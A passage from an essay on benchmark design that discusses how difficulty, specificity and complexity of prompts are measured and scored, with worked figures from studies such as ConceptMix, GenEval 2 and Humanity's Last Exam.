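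The ratings also predict results fairly well. Given one prompt that a model passed and one that it failed, a predictor trained on the ratings identified the passed prompt about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On benchmarks left out of its training, it was right 75% of the time.

ADeLe avoids relying on models by relying on people, and the researchers haven't yet calibrated its levels against real success rates. The more serious limit for generative benchmarks is that the scales cover only text and the prompts exclude tasks with several valid answers, which rules out most essays, adverts and pictures.

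Image benchmarks have tried simpler measures. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DSH-Bench*, test whether a generator can put a particular subject, such as the user's own dog, into a new scene. They grade the subject's reference photo by how much detail the generator has to preserve. A plain mug is easy, a container with readable lettering is medium, and a book cover with fine calligraphy is hard. GPT-4o assigned the grades and five people reviewed them. The researchers then compared the grades with three properties that software can compute from the photo alone:

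| Property of the photo | Easy | Medium | Hard | Correlation with grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of edges | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.37 |
| Texture contrast | 3.71 | 4.07 | 5.28 | 0.24 |
| Compressed file size, bits per pixel | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

All three measures rise with the grade, so the grades aren't arbitrary. But the correlations are weak, and edge density and file size barely separate medium from hard. The grades may still be sound, because a face has few edges, yet people notice at once when it is wrong. The results support the grades better, since all 19 methods did worse on the hard subjects.

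*UltraText Bench* (2026) grades difficulty by the amount of text a picture has to contain. Its 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, fall into three levels and require between four and twelve separate pieces of text. One prompt at the lowest level describes a bakery front with a shop name, a tagline, a menu and opening hours, 423 characters in all. The English score of the image generator Qwen-Image-2512 fell from 86.50 at the lowest level to 42.86 at the highest.

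Counting characters requires no panel of models and little judgement, but it captures only one source of difficulty. A single word in mirror writing would count as a light load, however hard it was to produce. Longer texts also give a generator more chances to make a mistake without requiring any new skill. Zhou and colleagues make the same point with an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every answer is right. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time would pass about 60% of such exercises, although the arithmetic is no harder. The number of demands is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and it has its own axis, complexity.

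### Choosing prompts because models fail them

Many designers try candidate prompts on current models and keep the ones that some model fails, rather than predicting difficulty in advance. Item response theory partly supports this, since a prompt that every model passes gives almost no information about how the models differ. The objection is that the resulting set is tied to the weaknesses of the models used to filter it.

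Selecting prompts that one model fails can distort its comparison with other models, depending on whether they fail the same prompts. Suppose two hypothetical models each fail 20% of a large pool, and the designer keeps only the prompts that model A failed. A then scores 0% on the finished set by construction. Model B also scores 0% if it fails exactly the same prompts, but it scores 80% if its failures are unrelated to A's, even though the two models did equally well on the original pool.

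Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from early 2025, excluded any question that a leading model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity’s Last Exam* (2026). GPT-4o's score of 2.7% is therefore largely a result of the filter. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini 3 later reached 48.4%. Some of that rise is real progress and some may be because Gemini 3 wasn't one of the models used to filter the questions, but the scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

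A strict filter also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The filter keeps 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, raising the faulty share from 5% to 34%. Something like this may have happened in Humanity's Last Exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions reviewed closely had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

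Humanity's First Exam, the source of the neon sign, has a looser filter. Kelly and colleagues wrote simple "seed" prompts and tried each one four times on each of five models. A seed qualified if at least one of the 20 attempts failed, so even a prompt that every model gets right 95% of the time would have a 64% chance of qualifying. The researchers then built families of four related prompts from the seeds, for a total of 544.

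The low bar helps explain why the five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. It also suits the benchmark's purpose, which is to measure how reliably models do easy things. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all four prompts in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This is good evidence that models still misread pictures that people find easy, but it doesn't mean that 73% of errors in everyday use are visual, because the figure depends on how many visual prompts are in the set. The researchers also built their categories from widely shared social-media posts about models' blunders, and kept only seeds on which a failure would look absurd. This excluded subtle errors, such as a slightly wrong clause in a long contract.

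Some evidence suggests that models share these weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, every model failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined visual tasks that five or more models failed, and found that typically 80% of the failures on a task had the same cause. Because it looked only at tasks that many models fail, it can't show how often failures coincide in general. Still, these findings make it less likely that such sets only capture the weaknesses of one company's model. They are weaker evidence that the sets will stay hard for later models, because today's models may share training methods that their successors will drop.

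In *MorphoBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewrite questions to make them harder for models. They ask a model which details it relies on, then blur or partly mask those details. On 476 questions with images, GPT-5's score fell by 5.7 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 0.8. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the difference between the two drops may be noise. Masking details may also make a question harder for people too, or leave it without a clear answer.

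A designer can keep most of the benefit of filtering by also scoring a random sample of the prompts the filter removed. Suppose the filter removes 90% of the candidates, and a new model scores 60% on the remaining prompts and 98% on the sample of removed ones. Its estimated score on the whole pool is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 98%, or about 94%. The 60% is more useful for finding weaknesses, while the 94% better predicts performance on the prompts the designer first set out to test.

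## Specificity: how far a prompt fixes the output

A prompt's specificity is how far it narrows the range of outputs that would satisfy it. "Design a logo for a bakery" is vague because thousands of very different logos would satisfy it. Far fewer would satisfy a full brief that gave the bakery's name, two colours and a typeface, placed a wheat sheaf to the left of the lettering, and ruled out gradients.

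These two prompts test different abilities. The vague one leaves almost every choice to the system, so the result depends on the system's assumptions and taste, while the brief mainly tests whether the system follows instructions. A system could easily do well on one and poorly on the other.

A detailed brief for a bakery logo is more specific than the prompt "a logo for a bakery", since every logo that fits the brief also fits the prompt. Unrelated prompts are harder to rank. For example, it isn't obvious whether "a sonnet about rain" allows more variation than "a red logo for a bakery". Specificity is also separate from complexity, since a prompt that makes only one demand, like "name the capital of France", can still be specific enough to have only one right answer.

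Some users write vague prompts because they would be happy with many different outputs, while others want something specific but haven't said what. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o label 3,580 prompts from five benchmarking datasets. It labelled 76% as open-ended, such as a request to summarise recent work on mRNAs, and 18% as missing essential information, such as a question about the best team in "the league". A question with missing information is awkward to score because many answers fit its wording but few fit what the user meant.

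### Ways of measuring specificity

Karmaker and Feng (2023), in *TELeR*, proposed a scale from 0 to 6 for how much detail an instruction contains. They wanted researchers to report the level of their prompts so that others could compare results fairly. One of their examples is a meta-review, an editor's summary of several reviewers' comments on a paper:

| Level | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
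| 0 | The reviews, with no instruction |
| 1 | The reviews and a one-sentence request to summarise them |
| 2 | A paragraph on what to cover, such as common strengths and missing references |
| 3 | Much the same points as a numbered list of questions |
| 4 | Level 3, plus a description of a good output, such as under 400 words and in English |
| 5 | Level 4, plus background information from a search |
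| 6 | Level 5, plus a request to justify the response |

Only some of these steps, such as adding a word limit, narrow the output. Turning a paragraph into a numbered list mostly changes the layout, and background information helps the model without ruling out any outputs. Karmaker and Feng also say that the levels don't apply to simple tasks, which excludes most short image prompts. The scale records how someone worded an instruction reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of how many outputs would satisfy it.

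Prompt length is the easiest measure of specificity to compute, but it fails when the extra words add no information. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) had a model write two longer versions of each caption for 5,000 photographs, one with real details added and one with padding such as "in the current situation, there are a total of three girls". Software then ranked all 5,000 photographs by how well they fitted each text. The right photograph should rank nearer the top when the text is more specific. The right photograph's average rank was 27 for the original captions, 12 for the detailed ones and 34 for the padded ones. The study tested captions, but image prompts usually describe pictures too, so the result probably carries over.

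Kim (2025), in *DETAIL Matters*, used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of words or word pieces in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th one before seeing it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Kim had GPT-4 write 30 detailed reasoning tasks and then two vaguer versions of each. Average perplexity fell from 45.7 for the detailed prompts to 30.3 and then 18.9.

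Perplexity is an unreliable measure of specificity because any unusual wording raises it. A typing error or a rare surname increases perplexity without ruling out any outputs, while "What is the capital of France?" is a very predictable sentence with only one right answer. In Kim's figures, detail and unusual wording went together in these rewrites, but that need not be true of prompts from different people.

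Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *PROMPT2BOX*, take the idea of a range of outputs more literally. An ordinary embedding turns a prompt into a point, whereas theirs turns it into a box in a space with many dimensions. The box stands for the set of valid responses, so a vaguer prompt should get a bigger one. The share of prompt A's box that lies inside prompt B's is

Vol(A ∩ B) / Vol(A)

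If A is "write a romantic adventure story" and B is "write a romantic story", all of A's box should lie inside B's, so the share is 1. Swapping the prompts might give 0.1, because most romantic stories aren't adventures. The researchers trained the system on about 200,000 examples, including prompts that GPT-4.1 had rewritten to be steadily more general.

In their main result, box volume had 45% less error than prompt length, but on a second dataset it had only 18% less. "Error" here means how far models' scores strayed from a smooth curve that falls as specificity rises. The test therefore assumes that more specific prompts get lower scores, so a measure that picked up some other kind of difficulty could also do well. A test on pairs of similar prompts gives more direct evidence. A model judge decided which prompt in each pair was more specific, and a hierarchy based on the boxes agreed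 with it 68% of the time, compared with 53% for ordinary embeddings and 50% for chance. The researchers left underspecified prompts out of their analysis, so box volume may be least reliable for vague prompts.

Variation across repeated runs of a prompt is also an unreliable measure of its specificity, because a model can fill in missing details the same way each time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports a test of this measure on programming tasks with vague descriptions. The programs varied more on average than those from the original descriptions, but on 50% to 73% of the vague tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, all ten of a model's programs did the same thing. Similarly, if an image generator drew the same wheat sheaf for every bakery, this measure would make a vague prompt look precise.

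Counting the important questions a prompt leaves open would be closer to the definition. Malaviya and colleagues had models write such questions, for example whether someone planning a trip to Switzerland wants it cheap or luxurious. This produced about nine questions per prompt, and human annotators judged roughly 76% of the ones they checked to be important. The count still depends on who decides what is important, but a reader can look through the list and disagree with it.

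### What extra detail does to scores

*More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) introduced PartialOrderEval, which tests a model on each programming problem with 41 prompts. The least detailed prompt gives little more than the function's name and inputs. The most detailed is a step-by-step description that GPT-4.1 wrote with access to a correct solution. The other 39 are summaries of that description, or copies of it with paragraphs or sentences removed. Hidden tests check whether the model's program works.

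On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28% with no description, 80% with a 50-word summary and 86% with a 100-word one. Its score reached 92% at 200 words, then fell to 86% with the full description. On 60 harder problems about running code in parallel, its score rose more slowly, from 48% with no description to 80% at 200 words and 97% with the full description. It solved 67% of these problems with the benchmark's original prompts.

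That 97% is partly a result of how the prompts were revised. The researchers tested the fullest prompts on this same model and edited or regenerated 19 of the 60 because the model wasn't passing often enough.

The hidden tests were also the same at every level, so extra detail never made the task stricter. It gave the model more information about a fixed target, and often about how to reach it. This is why the result doesn't contradict Bhuiya and colleagues, who expect specific prompts to get lower scores. Suppose a judge scores two bakery logos, one from the vague prompt and one from the brief. If the judge checks both against the brief, the vague prompt will almost certainly do worse, because it didn't mention the wheat sheaf. If the judge checks each logo against its own prompt, the brief is harder to satisfy because it has more requirements. A designer needs to decide what the judge will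 check before predicting whether specificity will raise or lower the score.

The benefit of detail also varies with the task and the model. Kim's detailed prompts raised accuracy by 47 percentage points on maths problems and by only 2 on decision-making, though with six tasks of each kind this is no more than a hint. There is better evidence on models from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Concepts*. They collected 1,500 visual metaphors, which are images that present one thing as another, and had a model write two prompts for each. One gives only the idea, in about 26 words, and the other describes the picture, in about 65. A model judge then answered multiple-choice questions about the images that the generators produced:

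| Image generator | Idea only | Full description | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 85.4% | 88.5% | 3.1 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.0% | 87.3% | 11.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 61.4% | 78.0% | 16.6 |

Chen and colleagues take this to mean that stronger generators can depict an idea without being told how. That seems plausible, but the questions came partly from the detailed prompts, so a generator that produced a different and equally good picture of the same idea could lose marks.

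More instruction doesn't always help. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, cut one to three sentences out of stories, news reports and encyclopedia articles, and had 20 open models fill the gaps. There were 9,142 gaps. The instructions followed levels 0 to 4 of the TELeR scale, and GPT-4.1-mini marked the results out of 5:

| TELeR level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
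|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark | 3.70 | 3.76 | 3.80 | 3.78 | 3.64 |

Scores rose as prompts became more detailed, up to a moderate level, then fell at the highest level. But level 4 was level 3 with worked examples added, and the researchers suspect that the examples drew the models' attention away from the story, so the fall is better evidence about worked examples than about specificity. More than a quarter of the fall came from one small model, DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B, which dropped from 3.32 to 2.33. The instructions probably did little to change the range of acceptable answers, because the surrounding text mostly determines what fits in a gap.

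Removing detail can even improve the output. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, had GPT-5-mini delete one requirement from each of many programming prompts and kept the tests the same. Average scores across ten models still fell, by 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval, where the prompts are short, but by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, whose competition problems come with rules, number limits and sample answers.

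Much of the difference seems to come from repetition within the prompt. In one LiveCodeBench problem, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive whole numbers, no two of which add up to k. The vaguer version omits "distinct positive" but keeps a sample in which n is 2, k is 6 and the answer is 3, which is 1 + 2. If repeats were allowed, the answer would be 2, which is 1 + 1, so the sample still shows that the numbers must be distinct. The vaguer prompt is therefore nearly as specific as the original.

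The net change on LiveCodeBench is also small because gains offset most of the losses. For the average model, deleting a requirement broke 38.7 working solutions and fixed 29.4 failing ones. One of the fixed problems was to find the shortest trip that visits every city on a road network. The original prompt capped the length of each road at a billion and included a warning about overflow, which happens when a number is too big for the computer to store. Given that prompt, the model subtracted the longest single road from the total length of a round trip, when it should have subtracted the longest route. Without the cap, it got the formula right. Akli and colleagues think the cap had steered it towards a memorised method that didn't apply.

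Some of the fixes may be luck, since almost any change to a prompt may tip a few borderline answers from wrong to right. The study's totals imply that typing errors and messy formatting, which left the meaning intact, fixed about 296 LiveCodeBench solutions across the ten models, while deleting a requirement fixed 294.

### Arena's prompt filter

In 2026 Arena used a language model to filter out image prompts that it considered too noisy, about 15% of the total, and recalculated its ranking from the remaining votes. Stronger models rose and weaker ones fell. Arena attributes this to votes on noisy prompts being a poor indicator of which model is better, so that including them narrows the gaps between scores. For example, if the better of two models wins 70% of votes on good prompts and 50% on the noisy 15%, it wins 67% overall, and removing the noisy prompts raises its share back to 70%.

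Most of Arena's examples of "underspecified or malformed" prompts aren't vague. One is a very specific request for a plain-text résumé that will fit on a single Word page and pass automated screening, but a résumé is the wrong kind of output for an image generator. Another describes a video with a slow zoom and a pan across a party, and a third is a joke about losing money on cryptocurrency. Only "Random sfw" ("sfw" is short for "safe for work") is plainly vague.

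The result is decent evidence for removing requests that no picture can satisfy, but weak evidence about vague prompts like "design a logo for a bakery". To test the effect of vagueness, Arena would need to remove only the vague prompts and see whether the ranking changed in the same way.

### Whether to leave vague prompts out

The main argument for leaving out vague prompts is that judges have too little information to evaluate the answers. A cheerful answer to "Is coffee good for you?" may be fine for most people but bad for someone with high blood pressure. When Malaviya and colleagues gave judges invented details about the user, agreement rose by 3 to 10 percentage points among model judges and by 3 to 5 among people. In some comparisons, the added details also changed which model won.

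If a benchmark stores one expected answer to a vague question, it may mark a sensible answer to another reading as wrong. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) reports that models scored better after the researchers rewrote vague questions precisely and kept the same expected answers, so some of the original errors may have been of this kind. Designers often prefer precise prompts, and BenchBuilder, an automatic method for selecting benchmark prompts, uses specificity as one of its seven criteria.

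Vague prompts, however, are a large part of real use, and people often can't write the precise version. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions with photographs from Korean online communities and paired each with an explicit rewrite. One user asked how to remove "this". The rewrite replaced "this" with the metal fitting left behind by a white ceiling hook, which the user may not have known how to describe. GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the original questions and 57.6% on the rewrites, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano went from 21.2% to 43.0%. A benchmark with only the rewrites would have overestimated how well both models, especially the smaller one, serve people who write vague prompts.

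The rewrites also describe some of what the photographs show, so part of the gain may come from making the pictures easier to interpret. The researchers kept fewer than 1% of the 86,052 questions they started with, partly by dropping those that were easy for models, so the set can't show how common such questions are.

Vague prompts don't always make models harder to compare either. GPT-5 led GPT-5 Nano by 27 points on the original, vaguer questions and by 15 on the rewrites. The image generators in Chen and colleagues' study also had more widely spread scores when the prompt gave only the idea. In both studies the judge used a fixed checklist. Vagueness seems to add noise mainly when judges have no checklist and each has to guess what the user wanted.

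Leaving out vague prompts would also hide a system's default assumptions. Malaviya and colleagues found signs that models' default answers suit users in rich Western countries better than others. A prompt that states the user's circumstances would make this pattern harder to notice.

It is probably best to keep vague prompts, score them separately and give the judge more information than the system has. *AM-Bench* (2026) does something similar for AI agents. It pairs each fully specified task with six versions in which the goal, context or constraints are missing or ambiguous, and it judges all seven against the same intended task. That is fair when the system can infer the missing information or ask for it, but it would be unfair to mark down a bakery logo for lacking a wheat sheaf that wasn't in the prompt. For that prompt, judges could check for things almost any bakery owner would want,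 such as a name that is legible on a paper bag.

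## Complexity: how many demands a prompt makes at once

A prompt's complexity is how many demands it makes at once and how they depend on each other. A demand is anything a judge could check with a single yes/no question. For example, a brief for a bakery logo might ask for a name, two colours, a typeface and a wheat sheaf, and a generator can get the name and colours right but leave out the sheaf.

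Three pairs of prompts separate complexity from properties that often go with it:

- *Difficulty.* "Prove Fermat's Last Theorem" makes one demand, which hardly anyone can meet. A request for a shopping list that follows twenty formatting rules, such as one item per line and no capital letters, makes twenty demands that are all easy.
- *Specificity.* "The flag of Japan" makes one demand and almost completely fixes the picture. "An animal, a plant, a building and a vehicle" makes four and allows millions of pictures.
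- *Length.* "Four green owls behind a tiny red bus" makes seven demands in eight words. A thousand-word email followed by "Is this polite?" makes one.

Complexity can cause difficulty because each extra demand is another chance to fail, as in an exercise of ten simple additions. A designer can count the demands before testing the prompt on any model, but the count alone doesn't determine how often models will fail.

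A prompt's complexity depends on how its demands affect one another, as well as on how many there are. To stretch the best image generators, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) wrote a prompt in *GenOlympiad* for 23 dice that add up to 131. The most that 23 dice can show is 138, so at least 16 of them have to be sixes. A generator that draws only 22 dice can reach 131 only with 21 sixes and a five, and one that draws 21 can't reach it at all.

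### ConceptMix: adding concepts one at a time

The clearest way to study complexity is to add demands while keeping everything else as constant as possible. *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) does this for image generators. Each prompt combines one object with k further concepts, where k runs from 1 to 7. The concepts come from eight categories: objects, colours, numbers, shapes, sizes, textures, styles and spatial relationships.

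1. *Sampling.* The first concept is always an object. Each further concept has a 1/4 chance of being another object and a 3/4 chance of coming from one of the other seven categories. The program draws again if there is more than one style, or if any category other than spatial relationships has more concepts than there are objects.
2. *Binding.* The program attaches each colour, number, shape, size or texture to a random object. GPT-4o decides which two objects a spatial relationship connects. It can add an object if one is needed, for example because nobody can tell whether a corgi is tiny when there is nothing beside it.
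3. *Writing.* GPT-4o turns the result into an ordinary description, with instructions not to add anything unnecessary.
4. *Validation.* GPT-4o rejects prompts whose concepts contradict each other. A triangular cat is out, but a glass horse can stay because it is merely strange.
5. *Scoring.* GPT-4o writes one yes/no question for each concept and answers it by looking at the generated image.

One prompt with k = 7 combines eight concepts, four objects with one property each: a heart-shaped piece of sushi, a glass fork, a tiny butterfly and a fluffy cactus. DALL-E 3 drew all four objects and made the sushi heart-shaped, but GPT-4o judged that the fork wasn't glass, the butterfly wasn't tiny and the cactus wasn't fluffy. The image therefore met five of the eight demands. Three of five people still said it matched the prompt, which is a good reason to ask about each demand separately.

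The researchers also left out concepts that image models of the time handled poorly even when they appeared alone, such as the number 6. A falling score is therefore more likely to reflect the difficulty of combining concepts. However, GPT-4o rejected between 13% and 52% of prompts, mainly because of shapes, and the share rose with k. Shapes were among the harder concepts, so the remaining prompts at high k may be a little easier than a random draw.

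### All-or-nothing and partial scoring

There are two obvious ways to turn the answers into a score. All-or-nothing scoring counts an image only if it meets every demand. Partial scoring takes the average share of demands met. If a system meets each demand with probability p, independently of the others, its expected partial score is p however many demands there are. Its chance of meeting all n of them is pⁿ:

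| Demands | Partial score, p = 0.9 | All met, p = 0.9 | All met, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 98% |
| 4 | 90% | 66% | 96% |
| 8 | 90% | 43% | 92% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% | 82% |

A designer can therefore make the same system look steady or appear to collapse by choosing a different scoring rule. The rule also affects how large an improvement looks. With twenty demands, going from 90% to 99% on each one raises the score by nine points under partial scoring and by 70 points under all-or-nothing scoring.

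Real scores drop under both rules as prompts add concepts. The table below gives Wu and colleagues' results for DALL-E 3 and later results for Qwen-Image from *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation* (Wi, Kim and Kim, 2026). The two studies used different judges, so the models' scores aren't directly comparable. The last column is the share of demands met raised to the power of the number of concepts. This is how often we would expect an image to meet every demand if the demands were independent and equally hard.

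| Model | Concepts | Share met | All met | All met if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 2 | 92% | 83% | 85% |
| DALL-E 3 | 4 | 83% | 50% | 47% |
| DALL-E 3 | 8 | 71% | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen-Image | 2 | 91% | 82% | 82% |
| Qwen-Image | 4 | 84% | 51% | 50% |
| Qwen-Image | 8 | 79% | 17% | 16% |

The last two columns match surprisingly closely, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the decline comes from simply multiplying the same success rate over more demands. If DALL-E 3 had kept meeting 92% of demands, it would have met all eight about 51% of the time. Multiplication therefore accounts for the fall from 83% to 51%, and the lower share of demands met accounts for the further fall to 8%.

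A change in the kinds of demand explains only a small part of that fall. Objects are usually the easiest concepts to draw, and under the sampling odds they make up about five-eighths of the concepts when k is 1 but only about a third when k is 7. Even if DALL-E 3 had never missed an object, this change would have lowered the share met only from 92% to about 86%. Most of the rest of the fall is probably because each demand is harder to meet when a prompt makes more of them.

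Wi and colleagues found more direct evidence of this. They generated ten images for each prompt and checked which demands were met together. As the number of concepts rose, the share of pairs in which meeting one demand tended to go with failing the other rose sharply. In one example, pushing a model to get the colour grey right often made it leave out the spider or the hammers.

This could be consistent with the close match to independence if two effects roughly cancel out. Demands compete within a prompt, which lowers the all-or-nothing score, but some prompts are easier than others in every respect, which raises it.

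Errors by the judge also multiply. If a judge answers each question correctly 95% of the time, an image that meets all eight demands would get full marks only 66% of the time. When Wu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with another judge, DeepSeek-VL, DALL-E 3's all-or-nothing score at k = 7 went from 8% to 18%. The ranking of models stayed much the same, so it seems more reliable than the steepness of the decline.

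The right scoring rule depends on the purpose. Suppose system A always meets nine of ten demands, while system B meets all ten half the time and only five the rest of the time. A scores higher under partial scoring, 90% to 75%, and B scores higher under all-or-nothing scoring, 50% to zero. B is better for someone who can generate several images and keep a perfect one, but A may be better for someone who will edit the result anyway. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu and colleagues combine the two rules. An image scores zero if it fails any basic check, such as whether the dice are visible, and otherwise earns partial credit for the hard demands. They also report a strict score. Reporting both takes little extra work, since the judge has already answered all the questions.

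### Where image models stand now

GenEval, a popular test from 2023, had 553 prompts, each with at most two kinds of object. By the end of 2025 it was nearly useless for comparing the best generators. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana, scored 96.7% on it when people checked the images.

Their replacement has 800 prompts, 100 at each level from three to ten "atoms". An atom is an object, an attribute, a number or a relation, so words like "a" and "and" are excluded. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. The prompts come from templates that combine 40 objects, 18 attributes, nine relations and the numbers two to seven.

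On the new set, human judges found that Gemini met 84.4% of the atoms but got only 32.3% of prompts completely right. The best model, Qwen-Image, met 85.3% of the atoms and got 35.8% of prompts completely right. Its prompt score is again close to the roughly 38% expected if it met each atom independently 85.3% of the time. At the highest levels of complexity, the average performance of the four strongest models was close to zero.

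These scores are for prompts that GPT-4o had expanded with more detail. Rewriting almost doubled the share of prompts that FLUX.1-dev got completely right, from 15.3% to 29.5%. *ConceptMix++* (2025) also found large differences after a language model reworded ConceptMix prompts. Models may therefore fail some complex prompts because they can't parse a dense sentence rather than because they can't draw what it describes. However, GPT-4o both improved the prompts and judged the images in that study, so some of the new wording may have suited the judge.

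Most later work uses an automatic score. For each atom, a model that can read images gives the probability that the image meets it. The score for the image is the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the n probabilities:

G = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

One low atom score lowers G more than it lowers an ordinary average. If nine atoms score 0.99 and one scores 0.05, the average is 0.90 and G is 0.73. But G is still much more lenient than all-or-nothing scoring, which would give that image zero. Without rewriting, Gemini's average G on GenEval 2 was 44.6%, although people judged only 31.0% of its images completely right.

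In *Look Back to Move Forward*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list a G of 63.4% for Google's newer Nano Banana 2, the highest for any model that generates the image in one attempt. Their own system, GenRevisit, reached 84.3%. It generates an image with Qwen-Image-2512, checks it against each demand, and then edits that image or an earlier one, using at most five attempts. Qwen-Image-2512 alone scored 29.0%. Some of the gain may come from fitting the judge, because GenRevisit chooses which image to submit by the benchmark's own geometric mean.

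*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) gives a better idea of why checking helps. Its starting model, FLUX.2-Klein-9B, had an average atom score of 79% and a G of 34%. Generating 32 images and choosing the best by an overall score raised G to only 42%. *EPIC* instead checks each demand separately. It edits the image to fix problems such as a wrong colour and usually starts again when the layout is wrong. This raised G to 71%, with an average of 13.6 generations or edits per prompt. The atom score rose much less, to 90%.

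None of the GenEval 2 prompts appears to be impossible. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) collected a satisfactory reference image for each of the 800 prompts, including those with ten atoms. It used GPT-Image-1 and Nano Banana to generate candidates and to edit the ones that were partly right. Today's generators can evidently meet all of a prompt's demands over several attempts, but not reliably in one.

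### Lists, chains and conditions in text

Wu and colleagues took their idea partly from Skill-Mix, a 2023 test in which a language model must write a short text showing k randomly chosen skills. The same arithmetic applies to text, but the demands often depend on each other in ways that a simple count doesn't capture.

The simplest structure is a list of separate rules, such as "use under 100 words, don't say 'luxury' and end with a question". A judge can check these in any order, and breaking one doesn't by itself break another. But rules that are easy alone can be hard to satisfy together, such as "use under 50 words" and "mention all twelve features".

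In a chain, each step uses the result of the one before, as in "Summarise this letter, translate the summary into Spanish and list the verbs in the translation." Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time if the previous step was right, and never otherwise. Its all-or-nothing score is 73%, the same as for three independent rules that it follows 90% of the time each. But its partial score is about 81% (the average of 90%, 81% and 73%), compared with 90% for the independent rules, because an early mistake makes every later step wrong too.

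A conditional prompt sets different demands in different cases. A shop might tell its assistant to offer a refund within 30 days and store credit after that, but always to refund faulty items. Only some of these rules apply to any one customer. If 80% of the test customers should get store credit, a model that ignores the conditions and always offers credit will score 80%.

Nested conditions make a prompt harder to test, since three yes/no conditions can create eight cases, and one test input can't show whether a model has understood them all. The designer needs inputs for each branch, including the rare ones, and should report results for each branch separately. It also helps to record the prompt's structure along with the number of demands, because five separate rules test something different from five rules inside two conditions.

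### When a count can stand in for difficulty

Because counting is convenient, some designers use it to label difficulty. *DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write image prompts from one to six components: subject, appearance, setting, movement and position, artistic format, and rendering details. It defines complexity levels by the number of components and also describes them as simple, medium and hard tasks.

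This ensures variety well, but components differ greatly in difficulty. When Wu and colleagues added a single concept to an object, DALL-E 3 scored 100% for colours and styles, 75% for numbers and 61% for spatial relationships. On those figures, "a blue corgi in watercolour" should be easier than "a corgi behind a truck", even though the first adds two properties to the corgi and the second adds only a position.

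*DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) instead sets difficulty by the kind of demand. Easy prompts involve attributes and actions, medium ones add counting and short pieces of text, and hard ones put more emphasis on spatial relationships. A separate hard level covers long text. At every level, prompts that test how well the image matches the text follow the same basic recipe of a subject, a constraint and one supporting detail. This prevents a long list of easy details from counting as a hard prompt, but it relies on the designers' view of which constraints are hard, and models may improve at some faster than others.

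*GenOlympiad* goes furthest in separating the two axes. Hu and colleagues made its 801 prompts hard by setting strict constraints instead of adding objects or conditions. In one, the model must draw a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The best image generator, Nano Banana Pro, met every hard demand in only 23.9% of the tasks that the researchers could score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which draws by writing code, did so in 40.5%, though its pictures were less attractive.

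Models can also differ much more on reasoning than on composition. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) scores image generators separately on each. Nano Banana Pro led Qwen-Image by 12 points on composition, 89.7 to 78.0, and by 33 points on reasoning, 82.7 to 49.3. Labeling both kinds of prompt simply as "hard" would hide most of that difference.

The number of demands in a prompt is a fair measure of its difficulty only under fairly narrow conditions. The designer should draw the demands at every level from the same pool with similar odds, as *ConceptMix* roughly does, so that prompts with more demands don't also contain different kinds of demands. Test results should confirm that scores fall as the number of demands rises. Scoring should also be all-or-nothing, because extra demands can raise a score that gives partial credit. If a model meets one demand 60% of the time and the designer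 adds another that it meets 99% of the time, its average score with partial credit rises to about 80%, while its chance of meeting both demands falls slightly, to 59%.

When these conditions don't hold, it is better to label the number of demands and their difficulty separately. Wu and colleagues did something close to this. They split their concepts into easier and harder groups, based on one model's results when k was 1, and built a version of the benchmark from each group. Scores fell as k rose in both versions, and at any given k, models did better on the easier one.

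## Combining the axes into a sampling plan

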